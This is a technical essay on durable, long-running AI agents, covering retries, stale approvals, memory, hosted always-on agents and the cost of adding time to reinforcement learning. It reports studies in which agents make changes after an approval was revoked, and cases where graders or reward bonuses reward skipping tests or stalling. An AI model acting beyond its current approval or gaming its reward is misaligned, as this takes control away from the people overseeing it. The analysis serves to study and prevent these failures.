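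Durable execution systems normally retry, so a step happens at least once and occasionally twice. *Durable Agents with Temporal* (roygabriel-dev-site.pages.dev) gives the example of an agent that creates a ticket, crashes before saving its number, and then creates a duplicate. This can also happen without a crash, because a response can time out after the change has gone through (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*). If that happened once in 1,000 orders, a company with 10,000 orders a year would get about ten duplicates.

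The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the program attaches to the order. The supplier's system stores each key with the order it produced. If another request arrives with the same key, the supplier returns the original order instead of creating a new one. The program has to choose the key before the first attempt and reuse it on every retry. It can, for example, build the key from the run's ID and the name of the step. If `place_order` generated a random key on each attempt, the supplier would treat a retry as a new order.

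Retries by the model are harder to detect than retries by the harness. A harness sends the same request again, but a model that sees an error may write a new tool call, perhaps with a reworded note to the supplier, and a key computed from the call's text would then change. A key based on the shortage, such as the part number and the date the stock ran low, would detect the repeat. But it would also block a legitimate second order, for instance after the supplier cancels the first, unless the harness issues a new key when that happens.

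Some services don't accept keys. For messages sent through them, *"Canceled" Doesn't Mean It Didn't Happen* (Bartak, 2026) recommends keeping the status as uncertain, checking with the sending service, and blocking automatic resending until the answer is clear. This matters most for actions that can't be undone. *Durable Agents* (tianpan.co, 2026) notes that an agent can easily undo a new GitHub issue and partly undo a discount, but can't undo a message to a customer.

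Duplicates can also come from outside. If the supplier's system sends its delivery notice twice, the agent might add the bearings to the inventory twice. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) therefore recommends that events go into an inbox, a stored list from which a worker program takes them, instead of calling the agent directly. The inbox can discard duplicates, keeps events through a crash, and prevents two events that arrive together from starting competing runs. Restate also recommends that the log reject entries from an old process once a new one has replaced it, in case the old one was only slow and is still running.

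### Approvals that outlast the facts

Replay restores the manager's answer exactly, even when it no longer applies. Suppose the manager approves a price of $10 per bearing on Monday, and a supplier outage delays the order until Thursday. By then the price is $12, or the company has tightened its spending rules, but the log still contains Monday's approval.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 since-fixed security flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code that let an action go beyond its approval. In 12 of them the approval never covered the action, and in the other five something had changed since the approval. For example, OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it, and it ran a queued action after its policy had become stricter. Two popular agent frameworks, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, also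 ran approved actions without rereading the approval or the facts behind it.

*Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026) recommends that an agent replay its saved state on waking and then verify its assumptions before it changes anything. The price can still change between the check and the order, so it is safer for the system that carries out the order to check the conditions in the same operation, for instance by accepting only an order for 500 bearings at no more than $10 each.

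Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, does this for approvals. When the approval and the order belong to different services, the approval service issues a single-use permission for that exact order, and the ordering service uses it up as it records the order. If the manager withdraws the approval before the permission expires, the order can still go through. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but makes a slow order more likely to fail. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds.

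The system also has to identify which changes matter. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent has read a data snapshot as validated. Both a routine audit update and a failed validation raise the snapshot's version number. A check that compares version numbers blocks the agent in both cases, while a check that the snapshot is still validated blocks it only after the failed validation. In the bearings example, a version check might reject an order because the supplier had corrected a typo in the product description.

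Expiry dates are easier to build. When a run pauses, Akka, which sells a platform for such agents, sets a deadline and fixes the list of people who may approve, so later changes in permissions don't extend the list. If nobody decides in time, the run goes to a wider group of approvers or expires with a recorded outcome. But a three-day limit allows an order after a price rise on the second day, and it rejects one on the fourth day even if nothing has changed. The manager could avoid both problems by approving up to $10.50 per bearing until Friday, which needs a deadline and a price check.

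The documentation of a package on PyPI, the public index of Python software, describes an approval given on Tuesday and new evidence that arrives on Thursday. The approval should lapse at once, and the agent should gather the new facts and ask again. If the agent can't do this, every changed fact ends the task and a person has to start over.

### Outcomes and runs that nobody sees

A log records the response to each step, which may not show everything that happened. An email server can accept an order that the supplier never reads. A stop request may reach a service too late, as with cancelled tasks in the Model Context Protocol. Bartak warns that restoring the old state afterwards can erase someone else's later work unless the write checks the version. For Stock Replenisher, the practical answer is to limit every wait. If no confirmation has arrived after a day, a timer wakes the agent to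 ask the supplier whether the order exists.

A run that never starts is harder to notice. Bartak (2026), in *The Agent Never Ran. Neither Did Its Alarm*, reports that the budget for GitHub Actions, the service behind the company's scheduled runs, ran out on August 31, 2026. The title indicates that neither the agent nor its alarm ran. In a log of completed runs, a day when the agent didn't run looks the same as a day with nothing to do.

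Bartak proposes deadlines, retry limits, a record of deliveries and a fallback, but hasn't yet shown them working across the company. The most important part is a separate service that sends an alert if it hasn't received a message by a set time. That service must not depend on the same budget or servers as the agent. The evidence is one incident at one company, so it doesn't show how often scheduled agents fail to run.

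### Changed code and shortened memory

Replay works only if the program still has the same steps. Suppose developers add a credit check before the manager's approval while 200 orders are waiting for delivery. When those runs resume, the log contains no credit check, so the program might check suppliers who have already shipped, or stop because the log no longer matches the code. *Durable Agents with Temporal* recommends versioning, which lets old runs finish under the old code while new runs use the new code.

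An agent's behavior depends on its prompt and model as much as on its code. During a three-week run, a developer may reword the prompt or switch to a newer model. The saved steps still replay correctly, but the remaining decisions come from the new prompt or model. Keeping the old prompt for runs already in progress avoids a change of instructions, but it delays a correction that the developer may have had good reason to make.

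A long task can also outgrow the model's context. Harnesses then replace older messages with a summary, and later summarize the summary. *Long-running Agents* (2026) describes how the original goal loses detail this way, which can lead to actions the user didn't ask for. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping a given detail, such as a spending limit, the detail has a 36% chance of surviving 20 summaries.

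The log is a better place for facts that the task depends on, such as the order quantity and the approved price, because it keeps the exact wording. The harness can put these facts into each new prompt or check them itself. *Long-running Agents* reports that for very long jobs, Anthropic went beyond summaries and had the harness rebuild the session from a structured handoff file.

What the harness saves affects how much the agent can recall later. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) splits long chat histories into sessions on consecutive simulated days, stops the agent between sessions and asks a question in the last one. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the model, Claude Code scored 91 with its built-in memory, and Hermes, another harness, scored 51 with its own. Hermes limits the size of its memory and rejects new facts once it is full. Adding a memory system without that limit raised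 Hermes's score to 74.

Saved facts also go out of date. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found 87 works that address whether a stored record is still valid before the agent uses it, but most do so only implicitly, by filtering what the agent retrieves.

### Always-on products

Several companies now sell agents that are always available. Anthropic's guide explains that such an agent is asleep most of the time and uses no tokens while it sleeps. An event wakes it for a run, in which it does its work and saves what the next run will need. The guide names five parts around the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. According to *Claude Managed Agents*, the hosted version that Anthropic sells under that name includes scheduled runs, saved state and permissions.

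Google's Agent Runtime starts agents in under a second and supports runs that last for days, according to *Long-running Agents*. When an agent needs approval, it pauses with its history and pending action intact, and the request appears in an inbox called Mission Control. OpenAI introduced its Dots agents in September 2026. In *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026), Keverenge reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer and can continue a project in the background. People can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions.

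Anyone who can put an event into the inbox can wake the agent, and the agent then acts with its own permissions. For an agent that reads incoming email, this includes anyone who knows the address. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* describes one way to contain this risk. The cooperative runs four standing agents, each with its own user account, a defined job and chat room, and a limit on what it can reach. Only a person has full control of the machine, and the agents should treat the content they read as data and never as instructions. Earendil's *Pi Durable* (2026), an experimental harness for durable agents, lets several people steer the same agent, so its developers have to decide whose instructions the agent should follow.

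The cost of an idle agent depends mainly on its computer. *Always-on assistants that are asleep most of the day* (Baeke, 2026) describes personal assistants built on a Microsoft Azure service that suspends a small virtual machine and saves either its disk alone or its disk and memory. The assistants keep their files and tools between conversations but are awake for only a few minutes a day. A machine that is awake for five minutes a day runs for 1/288 as long as one that never stops, though the provider may still charge for storage.

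Waking an agent after hours of inactivity also costs money, because the prompt cache has usually expired and the model has to process its context at full price. An agent that wakes 20 times a day and rereads a 100,000-token history each time processes two million tokens a day just to reload that history. Starting a new session with a few thousand tokens of notes costs far less, but the agent then has only the information that earlier runs wrote down.

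### What the model still has to decide

Once the harness handles the waiting, the model still has to judge whether a supplier's question needs the manager's attention, what to write down for the next run, and whether the plan still makes sense when that run starts. It doesn't need to estimate how long the manager will take.

Santos-Grueiro tested the last of these in 18 tasks. The agents prepared an approved change, which their instructions allowed only while the approval and its conditions still held. During the task, the approval or one of its conditions changed. The agents received either no signal, a notice that this had happened, or a tool for checking the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent completed the task without valid approval.

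| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The totals for Fable are lower because Anthropic's servers refused some of its runs as possible cyberattacks. The column without a signal makes the models look worse than they are, because the agents had no way to discover many of the changes. But in the 14 runs where the agents could have discovered the change with their ordinary tools, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead 8 times and Sonnet 9 times.

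The models differed more in how they used the status tool. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did in only 12. All three larger models obeyed a notice almost perfectly, so Sonnet and Fable could act on the information but often didn't look for it. Similarly, in *EnvOS*, showing Claude Opus 5 the new location of a clinic session worked far better than reminding it to check. If the harness can detect the change, sending a notice therefore fixes most of the problem for strong models.

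A service that enforces the check is safer still, but the model has to handle a refusal. In a coding task, the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. Without the check, the three stronger models published anyway in all 12 runs. With the check, they never published to the live system, and in 11 of 12 runs they used a test system instead, as their instructions allowed.

Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench. When the approval was revoked just before the change, the four models other than Qwen still made the change in every run. The official grader gave them full credit because it checked only the final database. Reinforcement learning with this grader would reward agents for acting on outdated approvals.

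These changes happened within a single task, but other studies simulate long gaps. Su and colleagues resumed conversations up to 120 days later, and *ReLiveGym* ran agents through weeks of replayed events. Jung and colleagues' SCLATE, from Apple, goes further by running unmodified harnesses on a simulated clock that runs at normal speed while the agent works and skips the idle hours. The computer's date command also returns the simulated date.

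MetaClaw is a benchmark of 30 workdays spread over 40 calendar days, in which an agent has to remember working rules from earlier sessions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.4% with Claude Code's built-in memory turned on and 48.6% without it. Built-in memory helped every model under both harnesses where the researchers compared runs with and without it. Among the models run without memory, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, partly because it searched the transcripts of earlier sessions, which the other models rarely did.

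In SCLATE, Jung and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B on the first 20 simulated workdays, using a larger model that saw corrective feedback as the teacher. On the last ten days, accuracy rose in all six combinations of harness and memory, by 8 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The gain was statistically significant in three combinations, two of which had no memory system, so much of the improvement may come from doing the tasks better rather than remembering more. When the model used a memory system called Hindsight, training also raised the share of its notes that named one of the benchmark's working rules from 24% to 41%.

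MetaClaw mainly rewards remembering, and its old rules still apply. Stock Replenisher also has to recognize when an old approval no longer counts. SCLATE's scheduler could test this by skipping three days between the manager's approval and the order, raising the supplier's price in the meantime, and scoring whether the agent asks for approval again.

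## What it costs to put a running clock into training

A developer who wants Stock Replenisher to recognize an outdated approval can't let three real days pass in every training episode. Even one 20-minute CI run in each of 100,000 episodes would keep sandboxes waiting for about 33,000 hours in total. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), which describes how to train open models as agents, ran 280 episodes at a time. With that many running at once, the waits would add about five days to the training run.

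Trainers can avoid most of this by simulating the clock, or by counting tokens instead of seconds. The three approaches compare as follows:

| How training represents time | Cost | What it leaves out | What an agent could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really waiting | Sandbox hours and often idle hardware | Waits of days, which take too long | Durations that never vary on the training servers |
| Simulated clock that jumps forward | Building the events and keeping all clocks consistent | Delays the designer didn't think of | Work that doesn't advance the clock |
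| Charge per token | Almost nothing | Time spent in tools | Slow tools, which are free |

### Waiting, simulating and counting tokens

Real waiting exposes the agent to whatever delays the training servers produce. If CI takes 20 minutes in every episode, the model can learn to sleep for 20 minutes, which is wrong for a repository where CI takes five minutes or fifty.

A simulated clock skips time in which nothing happens, as Gaia2's does when the agent waits. A trainer could do the same for CI by running the tests for real and holding back the result until 20 simulated minutes have passed. At 15 seconds each, roughly what scoring took in Yuan and colleagues' training, 100,000 CI runs would take about 420 hours, an eightieth of the real waiting time. This doesn't help with a build that needs 20 minutes of computation, and the trainer can't record that build's result in advance because it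 depends on the agent's edit.

The designer also has to decide what advances the clock. If only waiting and generating text advance it, an agent can run a five-minute brute-force search in the shell without using any simulated time.

Counting tokens, as Schneider and colleagues did to pace their games, is simpler. Outside such games, its weakness is that an hour-long tool call generates almost no tokens. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by the research team of the code editor company Cursor, describes a charge of this kind for a coding model. The trainers reduce the reward by

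$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ is a weighted sum of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. Each further unit of effort costs $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, for illustration, that is 0.5 after 3 units and 0.1 after 99, so a needless check costs more in a short task than in a long one.

$x$ doesn't include elapsed time. A one-hour sleep and a one-minute sleep each add one tool call, so the penalty for them is about the same. The penalty discourages an agent from checking on a build forty times, but it also favors one sleep that is far too long over two or three shorter ones. Cursor wanted the model to be quick on easy requests, and the team reports that the penalty taught it to call several tools in parallel.

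### Why slow tools leave hardware idle

The simplest training system generates a batch of episodes, waits until all of them have finished, and then updates the weights. The slowest episode therefore determines how long each round takes. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses 256 episodes per update. At that batch size, 100,000 episodes need 391 updates, so a 20-minute wait in every episode adds 130 hours to training. If 64 graphics processors (GPUs) at $2 an hour stand idle during that time, they cost about $17,000. Keeping the episodes' sandboxes open during the waits adds 33,000 sandbox-hours, which cost about $1,700 at an assumed five cents each.

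Some idle time arises within a batch. Older systems ran tool calls only after every episode had finished writing its next action. *VerlTool* lets each episode call its tools as soon as its own action is written. On eight GPUs, this cut the time to generate a batch from 193 to 98 seconds for web search tasks and from 111 to 91 seconds for database queries.

Asynchronous trainers also remove the wait between generating and updating. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes the usual design:

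1. One group of GPUs generates episodes without stopping.
2. When enough episodes have finished, a separate group uses them to update the weights.
3. After every few updates, the system copies the new weights to the first group.

In *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026), a system of this type trained 1.76 to 2 times as fast as one that alternated between the two jobs on the same GPUs, and reached the same reward.

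*Sandman* (2026), which describes a sandbox service for training, points out that a waiting episode still occupies one of a limited number of slots. With 1,000 slots and ten-minute episodes, a system finishes 6,000 episodes an hour. If every episode also waits 20 minutes for CI, it finishes 2,000 and needs three times as many slots to keep the trainer busy. *Maco-RL* assigns more slots to slower kinds of task for this reason. In its first stage, half of the slots went to fixing bugs in code repositories. With enough slots, the idle time can disappear, as in *LEGO-RL*'s asynchronous runs, where the median share of idle slots was zero.

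The other difficulty is that the weights change while an episode is running. An episode that began under old weights is a less reliable guide for updating the new ones, so *GLM-5* discards an episode if the weights it began under are too many versions behind. This rule may remove the episodes with the most waiting. Suppose the weights change every ten minutes and the limit is four versions. An episode with 15 minutes of work and one 20-minute CI run is three versions behind when it ends, so it is kept. With a second CI run, it is five versions behind and is discarded.

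Cursor's system and *Li²SAO* (2026) both update the weights during an episode, the latter between the agent's steps. Text written after a wait then comes from newer weights, but a rule based on the age of the episode's oldest text would still discard the whole episode. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a limit based on the fraction of fresh tokens, which should be less likely to discard an episode in which the agent wrote little before a long wait. The model's trainers also correct for the tendency of short episodes to finish first and dominate the early batches.

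In all of these systems, "asynchronous" describes the trainer, not the agent's environment. The agent in the sandbox can still send a command, wait for the result and find that nothing else has changed. *GLM-5* describes a search agent's episode as a strict alternation of reasoning, action and observation. A developer's use of asynchronous reinforcement learning is therefore no evidence that the model practiced waiting or handling late results. Conversely, a trainer that stops after every batch could still use an environment like Gaia2's phone.

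### Discounting by steps or by minutes

The reward has to give the agent a reason to care about time, because keeping the hardware busy doesn't. Reinforcement learning often discounts later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ per step, so a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) notes that the conventional framework has no actions that last for varying lengths of time. A one-minute sleep and an hour-long sleep each count as one step, so they discount later rewards by the same amount.

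The remedy is to use a semi-Markov decision process, in which each action has its own duration $\tau$. Bradtke and Duff, in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Continuous-Time Markov Decision Problems*, adapted standard learning rules to this setting in the 1990s. They multiply the value of the next state by $e^{-\beta\tau}$, which is the same as $\gamma^\tau$ with $\gamma = e^{-\beta}$. The table applies $\gamma = 0.99$ per step and then per minute to a 20-minute CI run, counting a sleep and the check that follows it as one step:

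| How the agent waits | Steps | Minutes | Discount per step | Discount per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every minute | 20 | 20 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Sleep 20 minutes, then check | 1 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sleep 60 minutes, then check | 1 | 60 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

Discounting per step makes the 60-minute sleep as good as the 20-minute one. Discounting per minute fixes that but makes twenty checks as good as one. A trainer who cares about both elapsed time and the number of checks needs a time discount and a penalty on turns or tokens.

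The discount rate also has to suit the task. An overnight review takes about 16 hours. With a discount factor of 0.99 per minute, a success after that wait counts 0.00006 times as much as an immediate one, so an agent that merged its change without the review would do far better unless the grader caught it. With a factor of 0.99 per hour, the delayed success counts 0.85 times as much as an immediate one.

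Some agent trainers don't discount rewards. *GLM-5*'s objective for agent tasks compares one score per episode, and that score doesn't depend on how long the episode took. The trainers could add a time discount by multiplying each score by $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the length of the episode.

Sutton and colleagues go beyond fixed durations by defining options, which are extended courses of action that can time out. They show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option when a better choice appears. A coding agent, for example, could stop waiting for CI when the first test fails.

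*About Time* (Roy, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) lets designers specify penalties for delay and rewards for timely actions. Its experiments used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every situation and action. A language model faces far too many situations for that, but the reward rules could carry over.

### When an episode runs out of time

A discount gradually lowers the value of a reward the longer the agent takes to reach it, while a time limit ends the episode at once. *Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on the software library, distinguishes termination, where the task is over, from truncation, where the researchers stop an episode that could have continued.

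*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that if a time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment. An agent that isn't told the remaining time can't learn this, and the best it can do is never jump.

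If the time limit exists only for the trainer's convenience, the learning rule should add an estimate of the reward the agent would have received had the episode continued. For a final step with reward $r$ that leads to state $s'$, the target is $r + \gamma v(s')$ instead of $r$, where $v$ is the estimated value of a state. With this correction, a simulated hopping robot trained in episodes of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps.

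GRPO and similar methods don't estimate how much reward an unfinished attempt would have earned. So when a coding agent runs out of time, the trainer usually has to score the attempt as a failure or leave it out.

Scoring a timeout as a failure may teach the agent to avoid long commands. Suppose an agent is 12 minutes into a 30-minute limit and has a fix that is 60% likely to be correct. The full test suite takes 20 minutes, so running it would exceed the limit and score 0, while submitting the fix untested would score 0.6 on average. Training would reward skipping the tests, which is a bad habit in a company repository with no such limit. This is an inference from the scoring rule, and the effect would depend on how often long commands hit the limit. Telling the agent how much time is left would at least let it learn to skip the tests only when time is short.

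Excluding timed-out attempts from training removes this pressure, but it may also remove any reason to be quick. The closest evidence concerns attempts that exceed a token limit. The Composer 2 team cites mixed results from excluding these, including a study in which outputs grew too long too quickly. The team saw no benefit from excluding them in small tests and kept them in training.

The server can also cause a timeout. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which about 16% of early training episodes had at least one failure caused by the sandbox. *GLM-5*'s trainers record why each attempt failed and exclude those where the environment crashed. If more than half of a group of attempts remains, they repeat valid ones to fill the gaps. Otherwise, they drop the group. A test suite that hangs is harder to classify than a crash, because the agent's edit may have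 caused the hang.

### What developers disclose

Published time limits leave little room for a 20-minute CI run. *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) stops any Python call after ten seconds and returns the failure to the model. Yuan and colleagues cap the whole interaction at five minutes, which is also too short, and *VerlTool*'s 20-minute limit would leave no time to fix the bug. *OpenThoughts-Agent* allows 30 minutes with any number of turns and gives zero reward to an agent that exceeds the limit. The coding experiments in *Li²SAO* allow an hour, enough for two CI runs and 20 minutes of work. *ClawGym II* (2026) ends long tasks at a wall-clock limit but discards attempts in which the sandbox failed. *Rufus-Air* (2026) limits tool calls, iterations and text length, but not time.

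Cursor has more reason than most to train on long jobs. Its report lists monitoring them among the model's uses and notes that developers increasingly give agents long-running commands and experiments. The model trains in the same harness that customers use. Cursor's platform can also save a running environment's disk and memory, which Cursor uses to recover interrupted episodes. In principle, this could also free a sandbox's resources while an agent waits for a person. But Cursor's description of the training environments doesn't give a time limit for commands or say whether any job outlasts a turn. Zhipu AI's description of its more than 10,000 software engineering environments omits both too.

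The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports more than 80 million episode runs across twelve training jobs, with up to 1,920 GPUs for updating the weights and 8,576 for generating text. A real 20-minute wait in each run would add about 27 million sandbox-hours.

Less is known about how the leading closed models were trained. Evidence on how OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models handle time comes mostly from tests and user reports, which don't reveal the tool timeouts or long-running jobs in their training.

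### Timely Machine: training with a budget in seconds

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward that depends directly on elapsed seconds. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on reasoning questions, text adventure games and small machine learning projects, each with a time budget. The clock counts the time the model spends generating text and the time its tools take. The researchers multiply the generation time by a factor that imitates faster or slower hardware. The machine learning code really runs, but the games respond instantly, so the researchers assign each move a simulated delay.

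For an attempt that takes time $t$ under a limit $T_{\max}$ and earns an accuracy score $r$, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & t > T_{\max} \\ r_f & t \le T_{\max},\ r = 0 \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T_{\max}}\right) & t \le T_{\max},\ r > 0 \end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ is a fixed reward for a punctual answer in the right format and $\lambda$ sets the size of a bonus for using the budget.

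Before this, the model learned from about a million worked examples in which a larger model used a timer. The table shows the percentage of answers that arrived on time when each question's limit was three quarters of the time it had taken without one. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME | GPQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 36.0 | 48.0 |
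| Examples with a timer | 46.7 | 48.0 | 56.0 |
| Examples, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 33.3 | 46.0 | 48.0 |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning with time budgets | 53.3 | 52.0 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement came from the examples. Training with time budgets added at most seven points, and the gain on AIME was from 14 on-time answers out of 30 to 16. The third row may matter more, because ordinary reinforcement learning, with no time limit, undid much of what the model had learned about finishing on time. The samples are small, but the result suggests that developers can't teach a model to finish on time early in training and then return to training without a clock.

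The bonus gives an agent a reason to stall. An agent that has a correct answer after 20% of its budget gets $0.31\lambda$ if it answers then and $0.99\lambda$ if it waits until 90%. In the paper's sample transcript, the model answered after 1.36 of its 5.31 seconds and so missed most of the bonus. Its reasoning grew longer with larger budgets. Ma and colleagues interpret this as the model adapting its strategy, but it could equally be padding. Extra time did little for the results on the machine learning projects, so there the bonus mostly rewards using time that doesn't help.

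The trained model did much better than the original Qwen3-8B on the text games and roughly matched far larger models. But all four games in that comparison were among its 16 training games, so the scores don't show whether it can manage its time in a game it hasn't played.
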